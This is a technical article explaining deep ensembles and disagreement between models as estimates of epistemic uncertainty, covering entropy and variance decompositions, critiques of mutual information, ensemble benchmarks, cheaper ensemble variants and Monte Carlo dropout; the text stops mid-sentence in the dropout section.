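# Deep ensembles and model disagreement as signals of epistemic uncertainty

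## What disagreement between models is meant to measure

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models, called members, that perform the same task so that people can compare or combine their predictions. In a deep ensemble, the members are neural networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The members give nearly the same answer on many inputs, but their answers scatter on others. Disagreement is the size of that scatter on a single input, and engineers widely use it to estimate what the models have failed to learn. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and the assessment of spoken language.

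Disagreement between models is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced by more data or a better model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself and remains however much anyone learns. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Every known method, physical or statistical, forecasts El Niño less well through the northern spring, so a network that spreads its odds in that season may not be missing anything a better network would know. But when McAfee and Barnes ran their networks on simulated years under strong future warming, errors grew because the inputs had drifted away from the training data. Disagreement tracked this increase in error, while the networks' estimate of aleatoric uncertainty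 became less reliable.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the features they receive. For example, uncertainty caused by blur in a photograph is aleatoric for a classifier that receives only the photograph, but becomes epistemic when a second camera is added.

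### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment about a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the training pictures show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on beaches because it has learned a simple rule that labels green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels.

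Suppose the association is perfect, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A rule about animal shapes and a rule about backgrounds then fit the training pictures equally well. Testing on held-back pictures does not help, since both rules pass. Underspecification means that several different rules fit the training data equally well, as they do here. The rules give different answers only on an out-of-distribution input, such as a cow on a beach, which comes from a different distribution than the training data.

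D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They retrained working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests on the resulting models. In every application, they found models that scored equally well on held-out data but behaved differently in the stress tests.

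They also separate underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they judge to be cancerous. The ink may carry information that the image of the lesion lacks, in which case the best-scoring model has to use it, and retraining with a new seed would produce the same flaw. Underspecification leaves room for ensemble members to disagree, since one may rely on shape and another on background, and these two will classify a picture of a cow on a beach differently. A structural conflict instead pushes all the members towards the same features. Even on an underspecified task, the members can be unanimous if green fields happen to be easier to learn than the outline of a cow in every training run.

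### Two ways to split the uncertainty

For regression, where the outcome is a number, the usual split uses variance. Let $M$ be the number of members, $x$ the input and $y$ the outcome. Member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$, its best guess, and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, its estimate of the noise around that guess. Write $\bar\mu(x)$ for the average of the members' means. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\right)^2 .$$

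An ensemble's total predictive variance is the mean of its members' variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. If two members forecast temperatures of 10 and 14 degrees with variances of 1 and 3, the aleatoric part is 2, the epistemic part is 4, and the total is 6.

Classification uses Shannon entropy in place of variance. For a distribution $p$ that gives class $c$ the probability $p(c)$, the entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 1 when two classes have half each. Let $p_m$ be the distribution that member $m$ outputs for the input, and $\bar p$ the average of these distributions. Then

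$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I .$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the mean entropy of the members is the aleatoric estimate. The difference between the two, the mutual information $I$, is the epistemic estimate. If the outcome follows one member's distribution, and each member is equally likely to be the right one, then $I$ is how much one would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which member is right. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members output the same probabilities.

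The choice between variance and entropy can depend on the loss function. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best available action. This expected loss is the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss, the standard penalty for probabilistic predictions.

An ensemble of two models is enough to show how the entropy split behaves. Both models receive the same picture, and each outputs a probability that it shows a cow.

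| Member A | Member B | Total entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In three of the four cases the averaged prediction is 0.5, so total entropy is 1 bit. If both members predict 0.5, the picture is ambiguous under both models and mutual information is 0. If they predict 0.95 and 0.05, each prediction is confident but the two contradict each other, and mutual information rises to 0.71 bits.

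Now suppose both members output 0.95 for a picture that actually shows a camel. Mutual information is 0, just as it would be if they were right, but the logarithmic loss is 4.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even bet. No measure of disagreement can detect a shared error, which is a mistake that all members make alike. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that ignorance common to all members is counted in mean member entropy and therefore labelled aleatoric. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

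Disagreement exactly measures how much an ensemble gains from averaging its members' predictions. For classification, McAfee and Barnes compute disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. This equals the difference between the members' average Brier score and the Brier score of the averaged prediction, where the Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label (lower is better). If two members give one animal probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the disagreement is 0.405. Whichever animal the picture shows, the members score 0.905 on average and the averaged prediction scores 0.5. The identity holds for any true label, but disagreement doesn't determine how much error remains after averaging. If both members give the wrong animal a probability of 0.95 on the camel picture, the gain is 0 and the error is 1.805 out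 of a possible 2.

### Uses of the signal, and how to judge it

The most direct way to use disagreement is to set a threshold above which the system abstains or passes the input to a human. With a lower threshold, the system answers fewer inputs and, if disagreement predicts errors, gets a smaller share of its answers wrong.

Disagreement can also guide which examples to label, a practice called active learning. Labels cost money, and Gillis and Trappenberg explain that total entropy is a poor guide to which ones to buy because it selects inputs that are irreducibly noisy. In the table, total entropy does not distinguish the picture that is ambiguous to both members from the one on which they contradict each other. Mutual information is higher for the second picture, where a label would rule out one member's prediction.

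Finally, disagreement can serve as a penalty during optimization. When a search looks for the design with the highest predicted score, it tends to find designs whose predicted scores are too high. The search can instead maximize the ensemble's average predicted score minus $\lambda$ times the disagreement, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. This works to the extent that the members' mistakes differ. A search meant to gather information would add the disagreement term rather than subtract it, to favor designs on which the members disagree.

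AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two standard measures of whether such a signal is useful. It measures how well the uncertainty score ranks inputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input the model got wrong has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen input it got right, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The same calculation can measure how well the score separates out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it.

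When errors are rare, most of the answers flagged for high disagreement can be correct, even if disagreement ranks answers well. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold flags 8 of them along with a fifth of the correct answers. A human reviewer then receives 206 answers, of which 198 are correct.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that an event occurs in 70% of the cases to which the model assigns 70%. A perfectly calibrated model can still be nearly useless. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a language model that ignores the context and always predicts each word at its overall frequency in text. Calibration also depends on the distribution of inputs, so a classifier can be calibrated on images of pastures and deserts but not on images of beaches.

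### Does mutual information deserve the name?

Researchers combined neural networks into ensembles before they described disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. In 1990 Hansen and Salamon proposed committees of networks that vote on each input, with the aim of reducing classification errors. The use of mutual information grew out of research on choosing what data to collect. Lindley, writing on the design of experiments in 1956, and MacKay, writing on the choice of training data in 1992, studied how much a new observation could be expected to teach. In 2011 Houlsby and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for active learning called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which, as Wimmer and colleagues note, was meant to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Gal and colleagues tied mutual information to epistemic uncertainty about predictions in 2017, and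 later work kept this usage. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still builds on the same split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information fails a basic requirement, that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a mutual information between bias and outcome of about 0.28 bits. Someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails knows much more, yet for them the mutual information is a full bit. One reply is that mutual information measures how much more predictable the next toss would become if the bias were known, which for an ordinary coin of unknown bias is not very much. That seems right, but it concedes the objection, because how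 much some missing knowledge would improve one prediction is different from how much knowledge is missing.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that if epistemic uncertainty is the part that would vanish with unlimited data, then mutual information computed from a finite dataset is only an estimate of it. They tested the estimate on models simple enough for exact calculation, in which unlimited data would certainly reveal the truth, and found that it could still be far off when there was little data. In some active-learning set-ups, BALD chose better examples to label than predictive entropy did, even though predictive entropy was the better estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty. They suggest that this is because BALD comes closer to measuring how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty about the parameters, and active learning adds only a little data at a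 time. They do not claim that this holds generally. If it does, BALD's success at choosing examples to label is not evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty in the textbook sense.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes the most radical criticism, proving that the measure and the textbook definition can contradict each other. The proof needs only a hidden coin flip and two regions of input. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are random and unrelated to the flip. In the second region, the label is the result of the flip. An ideal reasoner has 1 bit of uncertainty about a label in the second region, all of it mutual information. More data from the first region never reduces this uncertainty, but a single label from the second removes it completely.

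The cows and camels example has the same structure. A million more pictures of cows on grass would not show whether the label depends on the animal's shape or the background, but one labelled picture of a cow on a beach might. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from a different region can reduce. The boundary between them is gradual in practice. If one training example in a thousand comes from the other region, the model does learn about that region, but it takes roughly a thousand examples before it starts to learn.

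One could defend the definition by saying that "more data" always meant data of the right kind. Young answers that researchers still apply the definition literally, for instance when they validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. This answer is somewhat persuasive, but less so against active learning that labels the inputs on which the members disagree, because that procedure would select a beach picture if the unlabelled pool contained one.

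Young also has results on ensembles. In a noisy version of the two-region problem, the true mutual information is 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Estimates from ensembles of eight small networks were 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 at the end, when the members had almost stopped disagreeing because they had all converged on the best available answer, a hedged one. That result applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem, where a single best answer exists. For a model trained once on one dataset, Young analyses the linear case with more parameters than data points. There the variance between members on an unfamiliar input is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the reported epistemic variance even if the data are unchanged. Practical deep ensembles lie somewhere between these two idealized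 cases, so neither result applies to them directly.

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also suspect that disagreement between models trained from different random starts mostly reflects the randomness of training. They trained each ensemble member under a different assumption about how far future inputs would drift from the training data. Disagreement between these members detected out-of-distribution inputs better than disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble.

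## Deep ensembles: how they are trained and why their members differ

Deep ensembles became a standard way of estimating uncertainty after three DeepMind researchers, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, published *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They wanted an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, then the leading approach, which learn a probability distribution over their weights and require large changes to training. Their method requires very few changes because it trains several ordinary networks separately and averages their predictions. Competitors had long used such ensembles to win accuracy contests, but the three researchers believed they were the first to study them as a source of uncertainty estimates.

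### The recipe

Each member has to output a probability distribution instead of a single answer. Classifiers already do this, with one probability per class. A regression network usually outputs one number, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave theirs a second output for the variance and passed it through a function that keeps it positive.

The next ingredient is a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. A scoring rule grades a predicted distribution against the actual outcome. It is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities, and strictly proper, the sense used here, if every other forecast does worse. Suppose rain falls on 70% of days like today. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the average penalty is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so the exaggerated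 forecast scores better. Under the Brier score, which adds the squared differences for rain and no rain, the average penalties are 0.42 and 0.60. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic loss that most classifiers already minimize.

For regression, the recipe treats the outcome $y$ as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with the mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$ that the network outputs. The logarithmic loss is then

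$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

The second term penalizes errors, especially when the predicted variance is small. The first term penalizes large variances, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting a large variance everywhere. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. If the network typically misses by 3 on some kind of input, it learns to output a variance of about 9 there. Squared error alone does not include a predicted variance, so a network trained to minimize it does not learn to estimate the noise.

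The engineer then repeats the training. Every member starts from its own random weights and receives the training examples in its own random order. The members never interact, so they can train in parallel on different machines. Many older ensemble methods also gave each member a different resample of the data, a technique called bagging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging and got worse results. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data.

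In the last step, a classification ensemble averages its members' class probabilities. A regression ensemble produces a mixture of Gaussians, which is replaced with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. That variance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts in the formula given earlier. The recommended number of members is five. By the identity given earlier, the averaged prediction's Brier score is never worse than the members' average score. McAfee and Barnes point out that the same holds for any convex loss, including logarithmic loss. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member.

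Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested an optional extra called adversarial training. For each training example, they computed how a small change to the input would increase the loss, using

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range. The network then trained on the altered input $x'$ with the original label, as well as on $x$ itself. The purpose was to stop predictions from changing abruptly close to a training example. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this improved accuracy and both probability scores at every ensemble size, and it beat random changes. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly and helped less as the ensemble grew. It made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks, and the three authors concluded that it was not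 strictly necessary.

### The original experiments

The regression test used ten standard datasets and ensembles of five small networks, each with one hidden layer. The main comparison was with Monte Carlo dropout, which produces varied predictions from a single network by switching off random units. Deep ensembles had a lower logarithmic loss on eight of the ten datasets, although some of the differences were smaller than the error bars. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the loss was 1.38 for the ensemble and 1.99 for dropout. But the ensembles' typical error (root mean squared error) was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed this to their choice of loss, which sacrifices some accuracy in the predicted mean to improve the predicted variance. That seems plausible, since ensembles that they trained on squared error had smaller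 typical errors on six of the datasets.

Those squared-error ensembles also show how well disagreement works on its own. People often train a few networks on squared error and use the variance between their predictions as the whole uncertainty estimate. This omits the aleatoric part, so the resulting intervals are too narrow wherever noise matters. On a dataset of song release years, the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true years. On a dataset of Boston house prices, five such networks had a logarithmic loss of 17.28, compared with 2.55 for a single network with a learned variance and 2.41 for a full deep ensemble, so nearly all the improvement came from learning the variance. Ensembling helped more in a toy problem with 20 noisy points on a cubic curve, where its benefit grew with distance from the training data.

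Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested networks on classes that were absent from training. They trained the networks on MNIST digits and tested them on images of letters. No digit label is correct for a letter, so a good model should spread its probability widely. As they added members, the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction on letters rose much faster than the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of samples. For some letters, dropout still gave almost all the probability to one digit. They found the same pattern when they trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects.

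The letter I was an exception. The members agreed strongly on it because it looks like the digit 1. Adding members trained on the same digits would probably not remove this shared error.

They also trained up to ten large networks on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The error in the table is the share of test images for which the class predicted as most probable was wrong.

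| Members | Error | Logarithmic loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five members gave 88% of the reduction in error that ten gave, but the best ensemble size depends on the task. In McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts, performance kept improving up to about 10 to 20 members.

### Why members with the same data disagree

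The loss of a deep network has many low points at which the weights fit the training data about equally well. The starting weights and the order of the examples determine which low point a training run reaches. Ordinary linear regression with enough data has only one best set of weights, so every run that converges finds it.

Different weights don't guarantee different predictions. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, moves many of the weights but leaves the network's function unchanged. Explaining disagreement therefore requires comparing predictions as well as weights. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared both for three image classifiers with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

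In one experiment, copies of a network saved during the same training run had similar weights and gave mostly the same labels. Networks trained from different starting weights reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were almost perpendicular and their labels differed much more often.

Fort and colleagues next tested whether they could get the same variety by disturbing the weights of one trained network. This matters because many methods that need less compute, including dropout, sample networks around a single solution. They sampled by stepping in random directions, by applying dropout, and by drawing from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights late in training. Some samples were far from the original network in weight space but still made similar predictions.

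Less accurate networks disagree more because they make more random mistakes, so Fort and colleagues compared the methods at matched accuracy. Independent runs disagreed more than samples from any of the four methods. The gap was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

They also measured disagreement on unfamiliar inputs by showing images of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, with five networks for each method. Their measure was a form of Jensen-Shannon divergence which, as they define it, equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of networks.

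| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Copies saved during one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

Two ensemble members can be connected by a path of low loss and still compute different functions. Loss rises along the straight line between two solutions, but researchers have found curved paths of low loss between every pair they have tested. Fort and colleagues followed one such path and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant while the predictions changed. These results are usually pictured as a landscape in which height represents loss, each training run descends into its own valley, and sampling methods explore the floor of one valley. That picture is a little misleading because it leaves out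 the low-loss paths between solutions.

A random seed controls both the starting weights and the order of the data. In experiments that varied them separately, both made predictions differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. The order of the data mattered more when the learning rate was high. Even with identical starting weights and data order, runs on graphics processors did not give exactly the same predictions.

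Independent training does not make the members' mistakes independent. If two ten-class classifiers were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their labels would differ on about 19% of images, according to the formula that Fort and colleagues derive for this ideal case. Real runs disagreed less than the formula predicts for their accuracy, as one would expect if some features, like the green fields behind the cows, are easy to learn whatever the random seed.

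These experiments explain why deep ensembles disagree more than sets of networks sampled around one solution. But the disagreement could still reflect the random starting weights more than missing knowledge, so the experiments do not resolve the objections of Young and of Wang and colleagues.

### How deep ensembles perform when the inputs drift

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles comes from a benchmark that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues published in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on images, text and records of advertising clicks, then tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths.

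They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and several other Bayesian approximations. They also tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence with one number chosen on held-out data. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives the median result over the distorted versions of each test set, and lower is better.

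| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier score | CIFAR-10, calibration error | ImageNet, Brier score | ImageNet, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

The ensemble leads in three columns, and dropout is slightly ahead in the other. The differences in calibration are larger for severe distortions. At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 0.110 for the ensemble, 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. A single temperature chosen on familiar images evidently doesn't correct a network's confidence on badly distorted ones. On the advertising data, the Brier score was worse with temperature scaling than without it.

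The results on text were similar. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from ten newsgroups and tested them on posts from ten others, and only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the new topics. But stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, did best on rotated and shifted digits, although it was hard to get working on larger problems. Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble on advertising data after the researchers randomly replaced more than 60% of the category values.

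The ensembles did better than the other methods, but every method got worse as the inputs drifted. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were given sequences from those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. The ensemble did best, but its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its performance under moderate or severe distortion. Researchers still dispute whether a larger model can replace an ensemble.

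Their benchmark, like most of the original experiments, scores the averaged prediction and does not measure disagreement separately. The results are therefore good evidence that deep ensembles give better probabilities under drift, but only indirect evidence that disagreement identifies the inputs the ensemble gets wrong.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning and give them the top grade for both calibration and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. The grade is partly circular, since they define the top grade as performance comparable to deep ensembles. Their evidence comes from benchmarks by Ovadia and colleagues and by Gustafsson and colleagues. Some single-network methods also receive the top grade for detection. These compare the network's internal features for an input with those for the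 training data, and need only one pass through the network.

Gillis and Trappenberg also warn, citing work by Rahaman and Thiery from 2021, that the advantage of deep ensembles narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. One reason is that when members disagree, their averaged prediction is less confident than the average member. If the members are overconfident, averaging corrects some of that, but calibration could do the same with less computation. If they are already calibrated, the average tends to be underconfident. The warning applies most strongly to familiar data. On distorted images, the single networks that Ovadia and colleagues had calibrated in advance still did much worse than the ensemble, though their benchmark did not include an ensemble of calibrated members.

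### The cost, and cheaper ensembles

A deep ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and storage of one network, both in training and in use. Running the networks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Monte Carlo dropout also needs several passes for each prediction, but it requires training and storing only one network. Gillis and Trappenberg note that needing five times the computation can be prohibitive when training one network already takes a lot, and they recommend comparing methods at equal computation.

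Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest compressing a finished ensemble by training one smaller network to imitate it. However, a network trained only on the averaged prediction does not preserve the disagreement between members. Batch, masked and packed ensembles keep several members but use less memory or computation for each.

A batch ensemble stores one full weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member two short vectors, $r_m$ and $s_m$. The member's own weights are

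$$W_m = W \odot \left(r_m s_m^{\top}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The vectors strengthen or weaken whole rows and columns of the shared matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million weights, while a batch ensemble of five needs 1.01 million. The members can also process an input together in one batch. Wen and colleagues introduced the method in *BatchEnsemble* (2020) and concluded that it could improve accuracy and uncertainty as ordinary ensembles do, without their computing and memory bottleneck.

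Later evidence contradicts the claim about uncertainty. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST as a batch ensemble and as a deep ensemble, each with four members. The batch ensemble's members gave almost identical predictions on ordinary, distorted and out-of-distribution images, and their weights had a cosine similarity of about 1. The deep ensemble's members differed in both predictions and weights. The network was deliberately simple, but the result fits the near-zero epistemic uncertainty they measured for batch ensembles in their other experiments. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that all members of a batch ensemble receive nearly the same training signal through the shared matrix, which overwhelms the small differences between their vectors. They give batch ensembles the lowest grade for both calibration and detection.

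Masked ensembles, which Durasov and colleagues introduced in 2021, also start from one network. Each member uses a fixed mask that switches off some of the units, whereas Monte Carlo dropout draws a new random mask for every pass. The engineer chooses how much the masks overlap. When they overlap heavily, the members share most of their weights and behave much like dropout samples. Reducing the overlap makes the members more like separate networks but leaves each with fewer units. Training takes about as much computation as training one network, though each prediction still needs one pass per member. Gillis and Trappenberg rate masked ensembles in the middle on both measures and note that the number of masks and their overlap both need tuning.

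Packed ensembles, introduced by Laurent and colleagues in 2022, divide the units of one network into groups with no connections between them. The groups act as several narrow networks that run in parallel in a single pass. Because they share no internal weights, they avoid the problem that makes the members of a batch ensemble nearly identical. Each member is smaller than a full network, so the design suits tasks on which a smaller network still performs well.

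## Monte Carlo dropout and other Bayesian approximations

A deep ensemble consists of the few networks that training happened to reach. Bayesian inference instead gives every possible setting of the weights a degree of plausibility and averages the predictions of all of them. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that the researcher chooses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

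$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'} .$$

The result is the posterior, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over it:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw .$$

The numerator of the posterior is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, since it only takes a pass through the training data. The two integrals are hard because they run over all settings of the weights and have no closed form for a neural network. Approximating them on a grid is also infeasible, because a grid with ten values per weight would have $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points for a network with a million weights.

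Researchers therefore approximate the integral. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the methods into those that replace it with random samples and those that turn it into an optimization problem. In most of them, the last step is to draw several settings of the weights and average the resulting predictions. Each draw serves as an ensemble member, so the earlier formulas for variance and mutual information apply unchanged.

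### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. For each training example, it randomly sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training and rescale the weights to compensate, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on.

The network trains as usual, with dropout and with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. To make a prediction, the engineer runs the same input through the network $T$ times with a fresh mask each time. This gives $T$ outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$, whose average $\bar y$ is the prediction. For regression, the predictive variance is

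$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat y_t - \bar y\right)^2 .$$

The second term is again the epistemic part. The first term, the noise estimate, is the same for every input in this version and follows from the prior and the weight decay strength. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and extrapolated. Far beyond the training data, a network with dropout switched off predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With dropout on, the prediction was still absurd, but the outputs of the individual passes varied widely around it.

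The link to Bayesian inference runs through variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in some simpler family. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. Writing $q(w)$ for the simpler distribution, one can expand it as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) + \log p(\mathcal{D}) .$$

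The last term contains the intractable integral, but it does not depend on $q$, so it does not affect the minimization. Gal and Ghahramani chose a family of distributions for $q$ that matches dropout. Drawing from $q$ means taking a fixed weight matrix and setting each of its columns to zero with a probability equal to the dropout rate. Zeroing a column has the same effect as dropping the unit that feeds it, so each draw from $q$ corresponds to one dropout mask.

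With this family, running each training example through one random mask gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and this estimate is the loss that dropout training already minimizes. The second term is approximately weight decay. Ordinary dropout training therefore performs variational inference. It approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of random functions in which each function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution.

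This argument shows that training finds a good $q$ within the family, but not that the family contains anything close to the posterior. Every distribution in the family has the same unusual shape, in which each column is either at its full value or zero. If the dropout rate is fixed, so are the probabilities of these two outcomes.

### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

The best-known objection to Monte Carlo dropout is that, with a fixed dropout rate, the spread between passes need not fall however much data the network has seen. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) raise it in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue that many popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to sequential decisions. An agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty needs an estimate that falls as it learns.

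A small case shows why. Suppose the task is to estimate a single quantity from noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurements average 10. The network adds up the contributions of $K = 100$ units, each of which drops out half the time, and doubles the contributions that remain. If the contributions sum to $s$ before dropout, splitting $s$ evenly between the units minimizes the added noise, and the average squared error per measurement is

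$$(10 - s)^2 + \frac{s^2}{K} + \text{constant}.$$

The minimum is at $s = 9.90$, where the passes have a standard deviation of 0.99. This spread depends on the dropout rate, the width of the network and the size of the answer, but not on the number of measurements. A Bayesian with a very broad prior would report a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000, while dropout gives 0.99 in both cases. If the measurements averaged 100 with the same noise, dropout would give 9.9.

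Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, concede the point. With a fixed rate, they explain, a network can reduce its reported epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without ceasing to fit the data. Their reply is that the rate $r$ was always part of the approximating distribution and should be learned with the rest of it. When $r$ can vary, the KL divergence from the prior includes a term $-K H(r)$ for a layer with $K$ input units, where

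$$H(r) = -r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)$$

is the entropy of a single drop. This term pushes the rate towards 0.5. The data loss pushes it towards 0, because random masks make the fit worse. The objective divides the KL divergence by the number of training examples, so the data loss wins as examples accumulate.

Gradient descent cannot adjust the rate directly, since a unit is either dropped or not. Gal and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing choice with

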